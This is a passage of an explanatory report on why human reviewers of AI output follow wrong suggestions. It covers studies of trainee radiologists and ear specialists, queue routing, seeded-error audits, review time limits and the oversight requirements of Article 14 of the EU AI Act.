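Many systems send the reviewer the model's answer along with the case. This saves time when the answer is right, but a wrong answer can mislead the reviewer. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 20 trainee radiologists. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked. Each report had two versions, one with a suitable AI estimate of the cancer risk and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Trainees saw one version of each report, assigned a standard category for how suspicious the findings were, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy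 or a return to annual screening.

| Correct choice of what to do next | Suitable AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage trainees, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Early-stage trainees, cancer cases | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Advanced trainees, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Trainees who saw a wrong estimate still assigned the right category in 93 of 150 readings. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), according to the paper, they changed their management of the patient to follow the wrong estimate. But the trainees never recorded a decision before seeing the estimate, so in some of the 18 they might have made the same choice without it. The paper also concludes that trainees rarely chose the wrong category but the right management, and puts the rate at 4.3%. Its totals imply at least 26 such readings out of 150, or 17%, so the evidence that management decisions are especially vulnerable is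 weak. The evidence of harm to early-stage trainees is much clearer, though it comes from only ten people, who read text and not images.

The trainees often suspected that something was wrong. Their median confidence was 2 out of 5 in the wrong estimates and 4 in the suitable ones. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a similar gap between noticing an error and acting on it. A system of three language-model agents rated teaching videos, and experts checked the ratings, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21%) than after a correct rating (17%).

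Following the AI is often right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images without AI, and again three months later with its advice. The AI was right on 95% of the images, while unaided accuracy ranged from 54% to 79% across the groups of clinicians. When the clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted the AI's in 79.2% of readings. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones.

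These totals include few cases where the AI was wrong, and in those cases its advice did harm. The published counts imply between 41 and 46 readings in which the clinician's first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong. Clinicians gave up the right diagnosis in 13 of them, or about three in ten. When the AI's diagnosis was also right, they gave up theirs only about 4% of the time. Images that an AI misreads may also be harder for people, so the AI's advice may not explain the whole difference. Still, an escalation queue collects the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong, so reviewers there would benefit less from its advice than the ear study suggests.

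### How routing changes the reviewer's job

In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, the model is wrong on 5.2% overall but on 15% of the 300 that go to clerks. A company that measured its clerks' accuracy on a random sample of invoices would probably overestimate how well they handle the queue. The other 700 invoices contain seven errors with high confidence scores, which the clerks can't catch because they never see those invoices.

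If the clerks performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, they would notice about 20 of the 45 errors in the queue and wrongly object to about 25 of the 255 right answers. If they changed every answer they objected to, they could introduce more errors than they corrected. A clerk can usually resolve a disagreement by looking at the invoice again, but a doctor or lawyer may have no such simple check.

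Routing can also change the mix of cases that reviewers see. A model is often less sure about a category it has rarely seen, so it sends a larger share of that category to people. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays. Only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all new images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If 32 of 1,000 new patients had the condition, 12 to 15 of them would be among the 100 sent to reviewers, and the system would handle the other 17 to 20 by itself.

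Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images that one of these methods had deferred. Some people got an even mix of smooth and non-smooth galaxies. Others got mostly one type, and they were less accurate on that type. The researchers suspect that these people expected a more even mix and began to doubt their judgement after a long run of the same answer.

Pesenti and colleagues cite experiments showing that people searching images miss more targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one. Other researchers have found this effect in simulated airport screening and in real breast-cancer screening. A very cautious threshold could likewise make reviewers miss more errors, because it fills the queue with correct answers. The galaxy experiment found the opposite pattern, with more mistakes on the common type, so nobody can yet predict which effect will dominate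 in a given queue. Both effects contradict the assumption that a reviewer's accuracy stays the same whatever the system sends.

Reviewers may also become less careful with repetition. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of people reviewing code with AI, found a steady trend in approval rates, which it treats as a sign of habituation, but no decline in the language of the reviews. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because approval rates can also change with the quality of the code. But it suggests that a manager can't detect careless approval just by reading the comments.

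### Random audits and seeded cases

To find confident errors, somebody has to check cases that the system handled automatically. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only the flagged cases met the target for payment errors in 17 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised this to 25. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, the added review raised the number from 21 to 27. These results assume that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged to them. With that rate lowered to 60% and the AI flagging 80% of detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met the target without the added review and 24 met it with the review.

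An audit is only as good as the people who grade it. The earlier test for an error rate below 1% required 299 accepted cases without an error, on the assumption that graders notice every error. If they notice only 44%, a true error rate of 1% looks like 0.44%, and the test needs 680 cases:

0.9956ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 680

Auditors should therefore decide each case without seeing the AI's answer, at least at first. This takes longer than approving an existing answer, but an audit covers only a small share of the cases.

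An operator can measure how many errors reviewers catch by adding cases with known errors to the review queue. If reviewers catch 22 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 44%, with a 95% range of roughly 30% to 58%. The threshold formula for fallible reviewers uses the corresponding miss rate, which is 56% here. The test also needs cases known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every added error.

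The seeded errors have to resemble real ones, and they shouldn't be too common. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the experts' ratings concerned planted errors. Reviewers might catch a smaller share when errors are rare, so a test with many seeded errors could make them look more reliable than they are. Software must also remove each seeded case before anyone acts on it, so that a fictional prescription request, for example, never reaches a pharmacy.

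### A first judgement and a limit on volume

Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that several studies recommend this, but they didn't test it themselves. Unlike Utah's reviewers, participants in the spine-report test by Strong and colleagues did answer first. But no comparison group saw the model's answer first, so we can't tell from that test how much the order helped.

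A recorded first judgement also lets the operator count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, as the ear study did. But reviewers have to work through every case in full, which removes much of the time saved by showing the AI's answer. Recording a first judgement can't solve the problem Jabbour and colleagues found, because their clinicians missed treatments after the model had withheld its prediction.

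Limiting the number of cases gives reviewers time to do this work. At five minutes each, 300 invoices take one clerk 25 hours, or more than three working days. If a company expects the clerk to finish them in a day, the reviews will be faster and probably worse. Accuracy can fall even over a morning, as it did for radiologists reading mammograms in the study that Mou and colleagues cite.

However, giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee that they will review more carefully. The clinicians in the ear study had a minute for each image but took a median of three seconds, both with and without the AI's advice. Three seconds may be enough for an expert to recognise a familiar condition, but it isn't enough to check a contract clause against two amendments. An operator should record how long reviews take and compare the times with the results on seeded cases.

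A better confidence score can reduce the number of reviews without leaving more errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two agent systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. If the queue still exceeds the limit, the operator can make the remaining cases wait or accept fewer new ones. The limit is meant to protect quality, but letting the excess cases through unreviewed would in effect lower the confidence threshold.

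An operator can combine several of these remedies in one queue. The invoice company could mix the 300 escalated invoices with 35 random ones from the other 700 and 15 seeded ones, and give them all to the clerks without labels or the model's answers. The clerks would have no message to misread as a hint, and the random invoices would make the queue more like ordinary work. The 50 extra reviews would cost 250 at the earlier price of 5 each. None of these studies tested such a queue, and at 35 random invoices a batch, the company would need nine batches to audit 299.

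### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. These systems include AI that helps judges interpret the law and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The oversight measures must suit each system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

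The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also requires providers to supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output too much. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

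Article 14 doesn't require a confidence score, a person's approval of every decision, or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A training session on automation bias might help a company meet the awareness requirement, but awareness may not be enough. The trainee radiologists had little confidence in the wrong estimates, and some followed them anyway. Results from seeded cases would be better evidence that the oversight is effective, although Article 14 doesn't mention them.

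These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.
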